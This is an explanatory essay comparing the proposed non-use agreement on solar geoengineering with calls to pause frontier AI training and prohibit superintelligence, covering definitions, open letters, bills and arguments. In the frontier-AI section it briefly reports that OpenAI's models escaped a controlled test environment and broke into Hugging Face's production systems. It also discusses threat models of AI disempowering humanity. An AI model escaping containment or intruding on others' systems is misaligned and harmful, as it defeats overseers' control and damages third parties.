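# The solar geoengineering non-use agreement and the calls to prohibit superintelligence: a comparison

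## The two technologies and the proposals to stop them

Solar geoengineering refers to proposed methods for cooling the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back to space. Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No state or company has deployed solar geoengineering on a planetary scale, and there is no agreement that superintelligence exists. Both have drawn organised calls to forbid them in advance. In January 2022, a group of academics asked governments to agree not to develop or use solar geoengineering. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their largest models, and in October 2025 a different set of signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In 2026, legislators in Washington and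 London turned versions of the AI demands into bills.

### How solar geoengineering would work

Scientists have discussed cooling the planet this way since the 1960s, but few worked on it until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for serious research. He judged the attempts to lower greenhouse gas emissions "grossly unsuccessful" (quoted in Jinnah and Dove, 2025). In *Solar radiation management*, their history of the field's governance, Jinnah and Dove still class the methods as speculative. They also point out that reflecting sunlight does not lower the concentration of greenhouse gases, so it could only accompany emission cuts. Much of the literature abbreviates solar radiation management or modification as SRM.

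Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, describes four candidate methods: spraying sea salt into low marine clouds to brighten them, thinning high cirrus clouds so that more heat escapes, putting mirrors or shades in space, and stratospheric aerosol injection. The last is by far the most studied and is modelled on volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry and stable layer above the weather. The gas formed a haze of fine sulphate droplets that reflected some sunlight and cooled the globe by roughly half a degree Celsius before clearing.

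Aircraft would do the same on purpose. Most studies assume sulphates, because their effects are roughly known from volcanic eruptions, though researchers have also looked at calcium carbonate and engineered particles. Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, whereas in the stratosphere they last for a year or so before they sink. The cooling therefore depends on a continuous supply. If the flights stopped, it would fade within a year or two, and the carbon dioxide would still be in the atmosphere.

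Engineers understand fairly well how to get particles high enough. Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 kilometres, and the target height in the tropics is about 20. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner studied the logistics in 2018 and concluded that no existing aircraft could carry heavy loads that high, but that a purpose-built tanker could be developed without great technical difficulty. They assumed a programme that would halve the further growth in human-caused warming pressure. It would fly about 4,000 flights in its first year, add a similar number each year after that, and cost on average a little over $2 billion a year for the first fifteen years. That covers building and flying the fleet, but not monitoring or any compensation for harm. The cost is small relative to the size of the effect, which is why Talati calls the method potentially quick and cheap.

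Researchers understand reasonably well how such a programme would affect the average global temperature, but they know much less about its effects on regional rainfall, monsoons, ecosystems and farming. Nearly all of the evidence comes from computer models, and most attempts at outdoor experiments have gone badly. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate in the stratosphere, less material than a typical plane flight emits, and instruments would record how the air chemistry changed. In 2021 the team called off a test of the balloon platform in Sweden after Sámi leaders objected, although the test would have released nothing. The project ended in March 2024 without a release. The same year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt from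 the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment.

Other work continues, though it is all still far from large-scale deployment. By December 2025, when Talati wrote, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments overseen by a committee on which she sits. A start-up, Stardust Solutions, was developing a proprietary particle that it hoped to license and sell to governments. Another company, Make Sunsets, has released particles from balloons for paying customers, in quantities far too small to affect the climate; Jinnah and Dove list it as a "commercial deployment stunt".

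### Frontier training and superintelligence

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is an enormous set of adjustable numbers that determine how the system responds to an input. Training sets these numbers. Engineers feed the model text or other data, software measures the error in its predictions, and a procedure adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error. This cycle repeats over trillions of words. Frontier training is the training of the largest and most capable models of the day, and it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

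Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It serves as a proxy for power because bigger models trained on more data have tended to perform better, fairly consistently, and both size and data require more computation. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says most researchers "currently" agree on this. The institute, the non-profit whose staff wrote the March 2023 letter, offered compute as its answer to critics who asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Compute is also practical because a developer can calculate it before a run begins, from the number of chips and the hours, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

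Training computation is a rough proxy for ability, because better algorithms extract more ability from the same number of operations, and a model can also gain from further training on particular skills or from more computation when it answers. A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated. One of the American bills allows for this. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and a new secretary for AI would adjust the number every year. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a modern AI processor, would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such chips running without pause would take about twelve days.

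Superintelligence is harder to define because no example exists. The word usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats both as still theoretical. The definition at the head of this section, outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, comes from the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). That is a very high threshold, and legislation drafted in 2026 uses different ones.

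Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of the main American bill, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the day they introduced the bill, their release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the plan, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra could qualify as AGI. If he is right, the earlier wording might arguably have covered a product already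 on the market.

Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, whatever its scores on cognitive tasks. The British bill uses only that kind of test. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. A system could meet that test while remaining worse than people at many things. President Trump has made the word more ambiguous by announcing that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial", he said, "makes it sound fake".

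No existing system is agreed to be superintelligent, and by late 2026 there was no agreed way of recognising one that was. But the AI industry is large, several of its leading companies openly name superintelligence as their goal for the coming decade, and its products already do things their makers did not intend. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

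### Moratorium, prohibition, non-use

The term campaigners choose for stopping a technology determines what would have to happen before the activity could resume. Josh Horton sets out the usual distinctions in *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an explainer on SRM360, an information site about solar geoengineering. A prohibition is any act that forbids something. A ban is a permanent prohibition, which people seek when they think an activity is morally impermissible or its risks are unacceptable. A moratorium is a temporary prohibition, used to learn more about the risks or to calm a dispute long enough to reach a bargain.

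The standard example of a moratorium that ended is the one on recombinant DNA experiments. In 1974 biologists stopped certain experiments that joined genetic material from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, judged the risks manageable, and resumed the work under strict guidelines. Horton cites the episode as a precedent for a moratorium on some solar geoengineering activities, and the Future of Life Institute cites it as a precedent for the pause it proposed in 2023.

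Every moratorium needs a way to end, and the terms for ending it can make it hard to tell from a ban. It may end after a set time, such as the six months in the 2023 letter, and then work can restart without anyone having to agree. Or it may end when a condition is met, and then somebody has to judge whether it has been. Horton argues that when conditions are so onerous or vague that no one could meet them in practice, the moratorium has in effect become a ban. He thinks this happened with germline gene therapy, which makes heritable changes to human DNA.

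A non-use agreement is a mutual promise among states. Despite its name, the one proposed in 2022 also covers public research funding, outdoor experiments, patents and support in international bodies. Its proponents do not call it a ban, and they write that its duration "would remain open to political debate". Horton classes it as a ban anyway, because they name no conditions or procedure for lifting it. That seems a fair reading of the text, although the member governments could amend the agreement together. The similarly named "non-deployment agreement" that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended in 2024 would restrict research less. It would forbid deployment and large experiments but leave room for small outdoor ones.

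The October 2025 statement has the opposite mismatch. The signatories ask for a "prohibition", which sounds permanent, but governments could lift it once there was broad scientific consensus that the work is safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. By Horton's definitions that is a moratorium with demanding conditions, and the signatories do not say who would decide whether the conditions are met. Supporters of the demand use the words interchangeably. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, calls the measure a moratorium, a prohibition and a pause in one short article defending it, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Sanders and Casar are more careful. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, proposes to "permanently ban" superintelligence and to "temporarily pause" other advanced AI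 development until a federal regulator has written safety rules.

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted a decision that invited countries to consider prohibiting geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. The decision is not binding, and no country has acted on it. Some groups have described it ever since as a de facto moratorium, but this overstates its legal force, and Horton calls the description misleading.

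### The documents

The documents in the table differ in who wrote them and whom they addressed. Academics wrote the 2022 proposal and addressed it to governments. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It was addressed first to the laboratories, and governments were to step in only if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The 2025 statement names no addressee, though only states could impose what it demands. The bills come from individual legislators and would bind people and companies within one country. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, drafted the British bill. That bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would also have their governments seek international agreements against superintelligence. Sanders's separate bill on data centers has no such clause, but it would bar exports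 of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

| Date | Document | Author | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Open letter for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering | A group of academics | Governments | Commit not to develop or deploy the technology |
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Future of Life Institute | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
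| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute | None named | Prohibit development until two conditions hold |
| 25 March 2026 | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Senator Sanders | US Congress | Halt construction of AI data centers until new laws pass |
| 8 September 2026 | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel MP, with ControlAI | UK Parliament | Prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence |
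| 23–24 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | US Congress | Ban superintelligence for good; pause advanced AI for now |

Unlike the other proposals, the data center bill targets buildings, and its operative clauses do not mention superintelligence. It also sets unusually strict conditions for resuming construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would let construction resume only after Congress had passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products, protect workers, and keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the climate, among other things. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

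US state legislators have also proposed bans on solar geoengineering, with bills introduced in 37 states since 2023, according to SRM360's July 2026 count. These bills have little to do with the academics' campaign. Horton traces their language to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already secretly spraying the sky.

None of the demands in the table has become law. No country had adopted the non-use agreement when Horton wrote in 2025. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills that backbenchers introduce without government support rarely pass. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill went to a committee in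 each chamber of a Republican-controlled Congress, and Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes it as unlikely to pass. Sanders has said he will reintroduce it when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

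## The case for a solar geoengineering non-use agreement

The campaign began on 17 January 2022, when over 60 senior researchers in climate science and governance published an open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. The same day, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) published a longer version of the argument, *Solar geoengineering*, in the journal *WIREs Climate Change*. Frank Biermann, a professor of global sustainability governance at Utrecht University, leads the campaign with Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University.

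Most of the article's sixteen authors work on politics, law or development, and they write "as governance scholars". Their case is mainly about who would control the technology, and secondarily about atmospheric physics. Some natural scientists have joined them, including the Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, who is in the campaign's coordinating group. By 2026 the campaign's web page *This Initiative* put the number of academics in its network at over 630, roughly ten times the number at launch. *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering*, by VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues, reports that they come from more than sixty countries and that over two thousand civil society organisations support the call. The academics sign as individuals, not on behalf of their universities. The totals show that the campaign has grown, but they don't measure what share of the relevant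 experts agree with it.

### Unknown risks and weaker emission cuts

The signatories have three concerns: the risks, the effect on emission cuts, and the lack of any institution that could control deployment fairly. The effects of solar geoengineering would differ between regions, and researchers are unsure how it would change weather patterns, farming, and supplies of food and water. The signatories say the risks "can never be fully known". Biermann and colleagues are more cautious in the article, reporting "deep-seated disagreement" about whether anyone could fully understand the risks before deployment, or show afterwards that the intervention had caused a particular effect. They also criticise much of the modelling for assuming idealised conditions and a level of international cooperation that does not exist.

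On its own, uncertainty about the risks would be a weak reason for a ban, because nobody fully knows the risks of most new technologies and the usual response is more research. A May 2026 working paper from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response" but still favoured further study, including outdoor experiments. Members of the campaign replied in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026). They point out that UNEP itself concedes that field experiments are too limited in scope to settle how the global climate would respond. They also argue that the remaining uncertainties are largely political and that better models of aerosol particles would not reduce them.

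Campaigners for the agreement also make a legal argument based on the precautionary principle, a principle of international environmental law concerning activities that may cause serious or irreversible harm when the science is uncertain. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that if serious and unacceptable risks remain after an assessment, the principle justifies a prohibition even without full proof of harm. They also cite a recent advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. On their reading, anyone who wants to deploy solar geoengineering must show that it is safe and governable. The opinion dealt with states' duties on climate change in general, so its application to solar geoengineering is the campaigners' own interpretation.

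Researchers who favour further study compare the risks of solar geoengineering with the risks of a hotter planet. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reject this comparison. They accept that warming is dangerous, but see that as a reason to cut emissions, not to intervene in the climate a second time. Someone who expects emission cuts to fall short will find this less persuasive, because the choice may then be between two dangerous outcomes.

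The signatories argue that the prospect of solar geoengineering would itself make emissions cuts smaller. A government or an oil company can argue for delay as long as there is a plausible hope that the technology will arrive. Biermann and colleagues point out that energy companies have invested in delaying strict climate policies, promoting technical alternatives such as carbon removal, and denying climate change altogether. They thought the danger "particularly high" in 2022 because many governments were announcing targets of net-zero emissions by 2050.

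This evidence is indirect. Fossil fuel interests have used other arguments for delay, which makes it likely that they would use this one, but the evidence does not measure any effect of solar geoengineering on climate policy so far. In the article, Biermann and colleagues write only that such hopes "could" weaken commitments. Biermann was less guarded at the launch, when Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement* quoted him as saying that research "will instead simply delay and derail current global climate policies".

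Duncan McLaren, a researcher who signed the letter, offers a closer parallel in Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023). He had studied technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air and seen exaggerated promises and misleading models help companies that wanted to keep selling fossil fuels. He expects the same to happen if solar geoengineering research becomes routine before anyone regulates it.

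### Why no existing institution would do

Biermann and colleagues call governance their main concern. Someone would have to decide where and how to release the particles, how much to cool the planet and for how long, and who should compensate whom if something went wrong. Every country would feel the effects, though not in the same way, so Biermann and colleagues argue that every country should have effective control over the decision.

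Biermann and colleagues think this matters most for the poorest countries. When they wrote, 696 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day and over 820 million suffered from hunger, and these people would be least able to cope with a side effect such as a change in rainfall. Some supporters of research argue that the poor also suffer most from warming, so cooling could help them most, and that rich countries may owe them the research as compensation for past emissions. Biermann and colleagues reply that justice also requires giving the poor a share in the decision, and that relieving one injustice does not excuse another.

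Biermann and colleagues therefore argue that the states that developed the technology would have to place it under multilateral control and give the most vulnerable nations a collective veto, not just consult poor countries. They find no existing institution that could provide such control. The UN General Assembly cannot make binding decisions and has no enforcement powers. UNEP has a limited mandate, and in 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for it even to assess geoengineering. The UN climate convention is too weak. The Security Council can act against threats to peace, but not against any of its five permanent members, because each holds a veto.

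Voting would be another problem. Most UN bodies give each country one vote, and the United States or Russia would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for a technology of their own. No other voting system has universal support. A state that lost the vote might also refuse to accept the result. Some researchers have studied "counter-geoengineering", in which one country tries to cancel out another's cooling. Proponents of a non-use agreement argue that informal arrangements such as codes of conduct would not solve the problem either, because a few industrialised countries dominate the scientific networks, and expert panels cannot settle conflicts over values.

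Biermann and colleagues conclude that fair deployment would need "entirely new international organizations" with "unprecedented enforcement powers". Most of what they report about the UN is hard to dispute, but their conclusion depends just as much on the standard they apply. Someone who would accept a broad coalition of consenting states, without a veto for the most vulnerable, could agree with their whole survey of institutions and still think solar geoengineering could be governed. McLaren also thinks that just deployment is infeasible in the current global political economy, but he acknowledges that scholars of law and politics are divided.

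### Why the proposal covers development as well as use

The signatories want more than a promise not to deploy because stratospheric aerosol injection would be cheap. Once the aircraft and particles existed, a few powerful countries could go ahead over the objections of the majority. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman named this the "free-driver effect" in 2012. Whereas each country is tempted to ride free on others' emission cuts, the country that wants the most cooling from solar geoengineering can impose it on everyone else.

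The signatories argue that once the capability exists, no institution could stop a determined great power from using it, and states that had built it would be unlikely to hand control to countries that had not. Because they doubt that the technology could be governed after it is built, they want governments to prevent its development. They therefore want to stop public funding and outdoor experiments, including experiments that would cause no environmental harm in themselves.

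Development could also make deployment more likely. Biermann and colleagues warn of "locking in" the technology as infrastructure and policy. Expert assessments made in a few rich countries can become a kind of unofficial governance that sets the terms of the debate before most governments have joined it. The campaign calls this normalisation. The concern about emission cuts also applies to development, since the false hope the signatories fear would begin with research programmes, before any deployment.

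If the world's institutions are too weak to control deployment, they may also be too weak to prevent development. Part of the answer is that abstaining is simpler, because governments do not have to choose a temperature, pick a latitude or set up a compensation fund. Biermann and colleagues also rely on reputation more than force. Their agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, but they expect it to persuade funding agencies, foundations and large companies that the field has no future. If the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries joined, the supporters could also win votes in international bodies. Biermann and colleagues write that widespread declarations of non-use "alone will suffice" to reduce the incentives for research and development. The plan depends heavily on this claim, which they do not test.

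### The five commitments

In the open letter, the signatories ask each participating government to make five commitments:

1. It would prohibit its national funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering technologies, at home or through international institutions.
2. It would ban outdoor experiments with these technologies in areas under its jurisdiction.
3. It would grant no patents on them, or on supporting technologies such as the retrofitting of aircraft to inject aerosols.
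4. It would not deploy such technologies if third parties developed them.
5. It would object to making planetary solar geoengineering an established policy option in international institutions. This includes the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

The wording of the demand has varied. The journal article lists five commitments that an agreement "could" contain, and the letter lists the same five as ones it "should" contain. The *Non-Use Agreement* page on the campaign's website states that an agreement "must include at least" these five.

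The fourth commitment mentions only technology developed by others. Biermann and colleagues fill the gap with a broader promise at the core of the agreement, in which the signatory governments would assure one another that they would neither develop nor deploy solar geoengineering. The funding commitment applies to public agencies but not to private donors. Biermann and colleagues rely on voluntary action for private money, and suggest that philanthropic foundations could publicly declare that they will not fund development.

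The signatories exempt atmospheric and climate research "as such" and reject broad limits on academic freedom. They would also allow exceptions for less dangerous approaches, such as localised changes to surface albedo, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects. Painting roofs white would be one such change. In the article, Biermann and colleagues also distinguish planetary schemes from local ones, such as brightening clouds to protect the Great Barrier Reef, but they do not say outright that an agreement would permit cloud brightening.

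Research on volcanoes or air pollution can also inform solar geoengineering. Biermann and colleagues consider this dual-use problem limited because the agreement would mainly cover programmes that explicitly aim at planetary solar geoengineering, as shown by their research proposals or funding requests, or that need a public licence, as Harvard's planned balloon experiment in Sweden did. Whether the agreement covers a project would therefore depend largely on its declared purpose, so the same measurement of stratospheric chemistry could be allowed in a study of volcanic eruptions but forbidden in a project on aerosol injection.

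It is less clear whether the agreement would restrict computer modelling. None of the five commitments mentions it, and the ban on public money applies to "the development of technologies", which would not ordinarily include building a climate model. But the agreement's proposers also hope that it will reduce incentives for further research, and McLaren reports that some of the more vocal supporters want to defund or tightly regulate all research on solar geoengineering. He thinks the letter leaves room for legitimate science, though he concedes that people can easily read it as a wider ban.

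The signatories leave the agreement's duration open and name no condition for lifting it. Two of their three concerns could eventually go away. The fear of weaker emission cuts would fade once the world had largely decarbonised, and the objection about governance applies to the "current" international system, so new institutions could in principle resolve it. But if the risks "can never be fully known", no amount of evidence could remove the third concern, so a government that took the phrase literally would never have grounds to lift the ban.

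### Three ways to begin without a treaty

Critics of the proposal soon asked how negotiations could start when powerful states might refuse to take part. In 2022, Biermann and colleagues suggested that a coalition of like-minded governments could go first. VanDeveer and colleagues, including Biermann and Gupta, later developed this idea into three pathways. Any of them could lead to a binding UN treaty without having to start with one, and the result might be several overlapping agreements.

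In the first pathway, civil society leads. National academies, research funders and campaign groups would adopt their own restrictions. A funder might refuse grants, and an academy might declare the work unacceptable. Sympathetic governments would later turn the emerging norm into law. VanDeveer and colleagues' main model is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because it grew out of a campaign that six non-governmental organisations founded. They see the beginnings of something similar at the 2023 UN climate conference, where the Climate Action Network, which has thousands of member groups, dismissed solar geoengineering as one of several "false solutions" and called for a global non-use agreement.

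The second pathway would be regional, with bodies such as the African Union and the European Union working alongside civil society. States in a region often share interests and already coordinate their positions in negotiations, so they could adopt domestic rules first and a regional treaty afterwards. African states did this with hazardous waste, agreeing an import ban stricter than the global convention. Latin America is another candidate. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments after the balloon company Make Sunsets released particles over its territory without permission.

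African governments have gone furthest in supporting non-use. In August 2023, the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use" of solar geoengineering, and African governments defended that position at the UN Environment Assembly the following February. Hassan (2025), in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, reports that the ministers repeated the call in 2025 and urged African states to work towards a UN General Assembly resolution. She adds that civil society was largely absent from the ministers' process. This is a difficulty for a pathway that assumes governments and civil society will act together. She also notes that the 2022 proposal came mainly from institutions in the Global North. Hassan's organisation promotes public deliberation about solar geoengineering and takes no side on its use.

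The third pathway is a club of states. Campaigners would lobby governments one at a time until a few were ready to sign a first agreement, which others could then join. VanDeveer and colleagues call this a "Schengen-style" approach, after the agreement to ease checks at shared borders that five European countries signed and many more later joined. They imagine founding members from Latin America, the Pacific Islands, Europe and Africa. There are some potential candidates. Vanuatu has voiced support for non-use, and in late 2023 the European Parliament urged the European Commission and EU member states to initiate an agreement.

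In practice the pathways overlap. A decision by African ministers could lead to a regional treaty or supply the first members of a club. So far the three pathways have produced declarations and one announced national ban, but no agreement between states. Another weakness of all three is that the governments most likely to join are not the ones most able to deploy. In response, VanDeveer and colleagues again cite the landmine treaty. The United States never ratified it, yet American policy on landmines became more restrictive over time. The comparison is imperfect because a country that clears its own landmines benefits even if others keep theirs, whereas a non-use pledge does not directly protect its members if a capable state stays out and deploys.

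### A version that would allow research

Some supporters of restrictions want research to continue. In his 2023 article, McLaren said he would prefer to implement the non-use call as a moratorium. Governments would rule out deployment for now and use the time to debate the technology and assess its risks. Research could continue under international rules, as it can under the restrictions on fertilising the ocean with iron, which contain defined exceptions for legitimate science. He said the results of well-governed research might change his mind about a ban on development and deployment. He also feared that banning all research would let research advocates claim they were being censored, and might encourage opponents of climate policy to rally around solar geoengineering.

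McLaren and Corry returned to the idea in *Solar geoengineering research faces geopolitical deadlock* (*Science*, January 2025), proposing that an agreement not to deploy might enable responsible research. The 2022 letter called for development and use to stop together, whereas under this proposal a promise about use would make some of the research acceptable. Much of the opposition to experiments comes from people who see them as the first step towards deployment, so the same experiments would look less threatening if governments credibly ruled deployment out.

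A non-deployment agreement would have to resolve a disagreement that was evident at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024. *African Countries Call for the Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering*, an account on the campaign's website, reports that Vanuatu, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Colombia eventually supported the African group's position. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed even a multilateral process for gathering information, arguing that it would put policy before science. A non-deployment agreement would partly satisfy both sides by giving African and Pacific governments a commitment against use and letting countries with research programmes continue them under agreed rules.

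An agreement would also have to satisfy people with opposite reasons for signing. Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*, which argues against a moratorium, distinguishes supporters who want to prevent solar geoengineering altogether from those who want a "safe space" for research. The first group would try to make the moratorium as hard as possible to end, while the second would prefer a short, fixed term. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues are closer to the first group. They accept that legitimate research deserves protection, but they want to ban outdoor experiments, which they describe as "learning by doing" on the way to deployment.

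## The case for halting frontier AI training and prohibiting superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause, and some people who shared the institute's concerns argued that six months was far too short. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no end date.

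### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause, although its proposal that regulators track large pools of computing power would have been a first step.

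The signatories' main complaint was that "unelected tech leaders" were deciding whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or become minds that might eventually replace people. They said laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also argued that it was time for independent review before training new systems and for limits on how fast the computation used for them grew, which OpenAI had recently written might be important "at some point".

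The pause was meant to give laboratories and independent experts time to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts use that standard for criminal convictions, and the signatories did not say what evidence would meet it for an AI model. Meanwhile, researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy, and developers would help governments set up new regulators, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

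Nine days after the date on the letter, staff at the Future of Life Institute published answers to common questions, noting that they did not necessarily speak for the signatories. They explained that the pause would apply only to "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4, and would not end AI research or remove existing products from the market. They argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by launching a system that might be uncontrollable. They also denied neglecting the harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation.

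The organisers demanded only six months without larger training runs, but their answers also show they hoped for more. Their "central hope" was that the companies would use the time to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. They thought the companies would welcome a pause if competition allowed it, and that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve the pressure on each of them. Staff accepted that the regulatory measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and described the pause as a way to "channel the political will" for them. So the institute never claimed that six months would make powerful AI safe. The short term made the request easier to grant, but the pause could have ended with nothing settled.

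The letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune*, and 27,565 by 5 May. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, and academic researchers such as Bengio and Russell. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before its release and others added the names of people who had not signed. The institute later tightened its checks, and it acknowledged that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of the text.

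No such pause took place, and no government imposed the moratorium proposed as a fallback. In October 2025, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* described the leading companies as still racing to create superintelligence. The article discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The organisers could say that this confirmed their warning that competition would keep companies from stopping, but one would equally expect it if the companies had simply not wanted to stop.

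### Calls for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of superhuman AI for some twenty years, declined to sign the letter and explained why in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories were worried about "human-competitive" systems, whereas the real danger would come from systems smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. If anyone built such a system with anything like current methods, he expected the most likely result to be the death of everyone on Earth. The system could kill people without hating them, because it did not care about them and could use the same resources for something else.

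He objected to a six-month pause because he thought the safety work would take much longer. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he expected a failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone. He also saw no plan that a short pause would help to complete. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match what people want. By his account, DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had no plan at all.

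He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at "some risk of nuclear exchange".

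That passage caused an uproar, and Yudkowsky added clarifications within two days. He meant that the allies should be willing to bomb a dangerous data center with conventional, not nuclear, weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should say so well in advance, because wars start when countries misjudge one another's intentions. The closest precedent he gave was Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He admitted that he did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

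How much of this argument someone accepts depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is. For someone nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, almost any enforcement risk is worth taking. Someone who puts the probability at 10 per cent might still want a halt, but would have much more reason to hesitate before risking a nuclear war to enforce it. Yudkowsky's article gives his conclusion and some of his reasoning, but does not try to show that the probability is close to one.

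The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept GPT-4 as its threshold but dropped the time limit. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal, training of more powerful systems would stop until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or seemed likely to be more capable. PauseAI accepts that researchers may never solve alignment, in which case such training would never resume. Solving alignment would not be enough for training to resume, because the group thinks that no single company or country should control a superintelligence.

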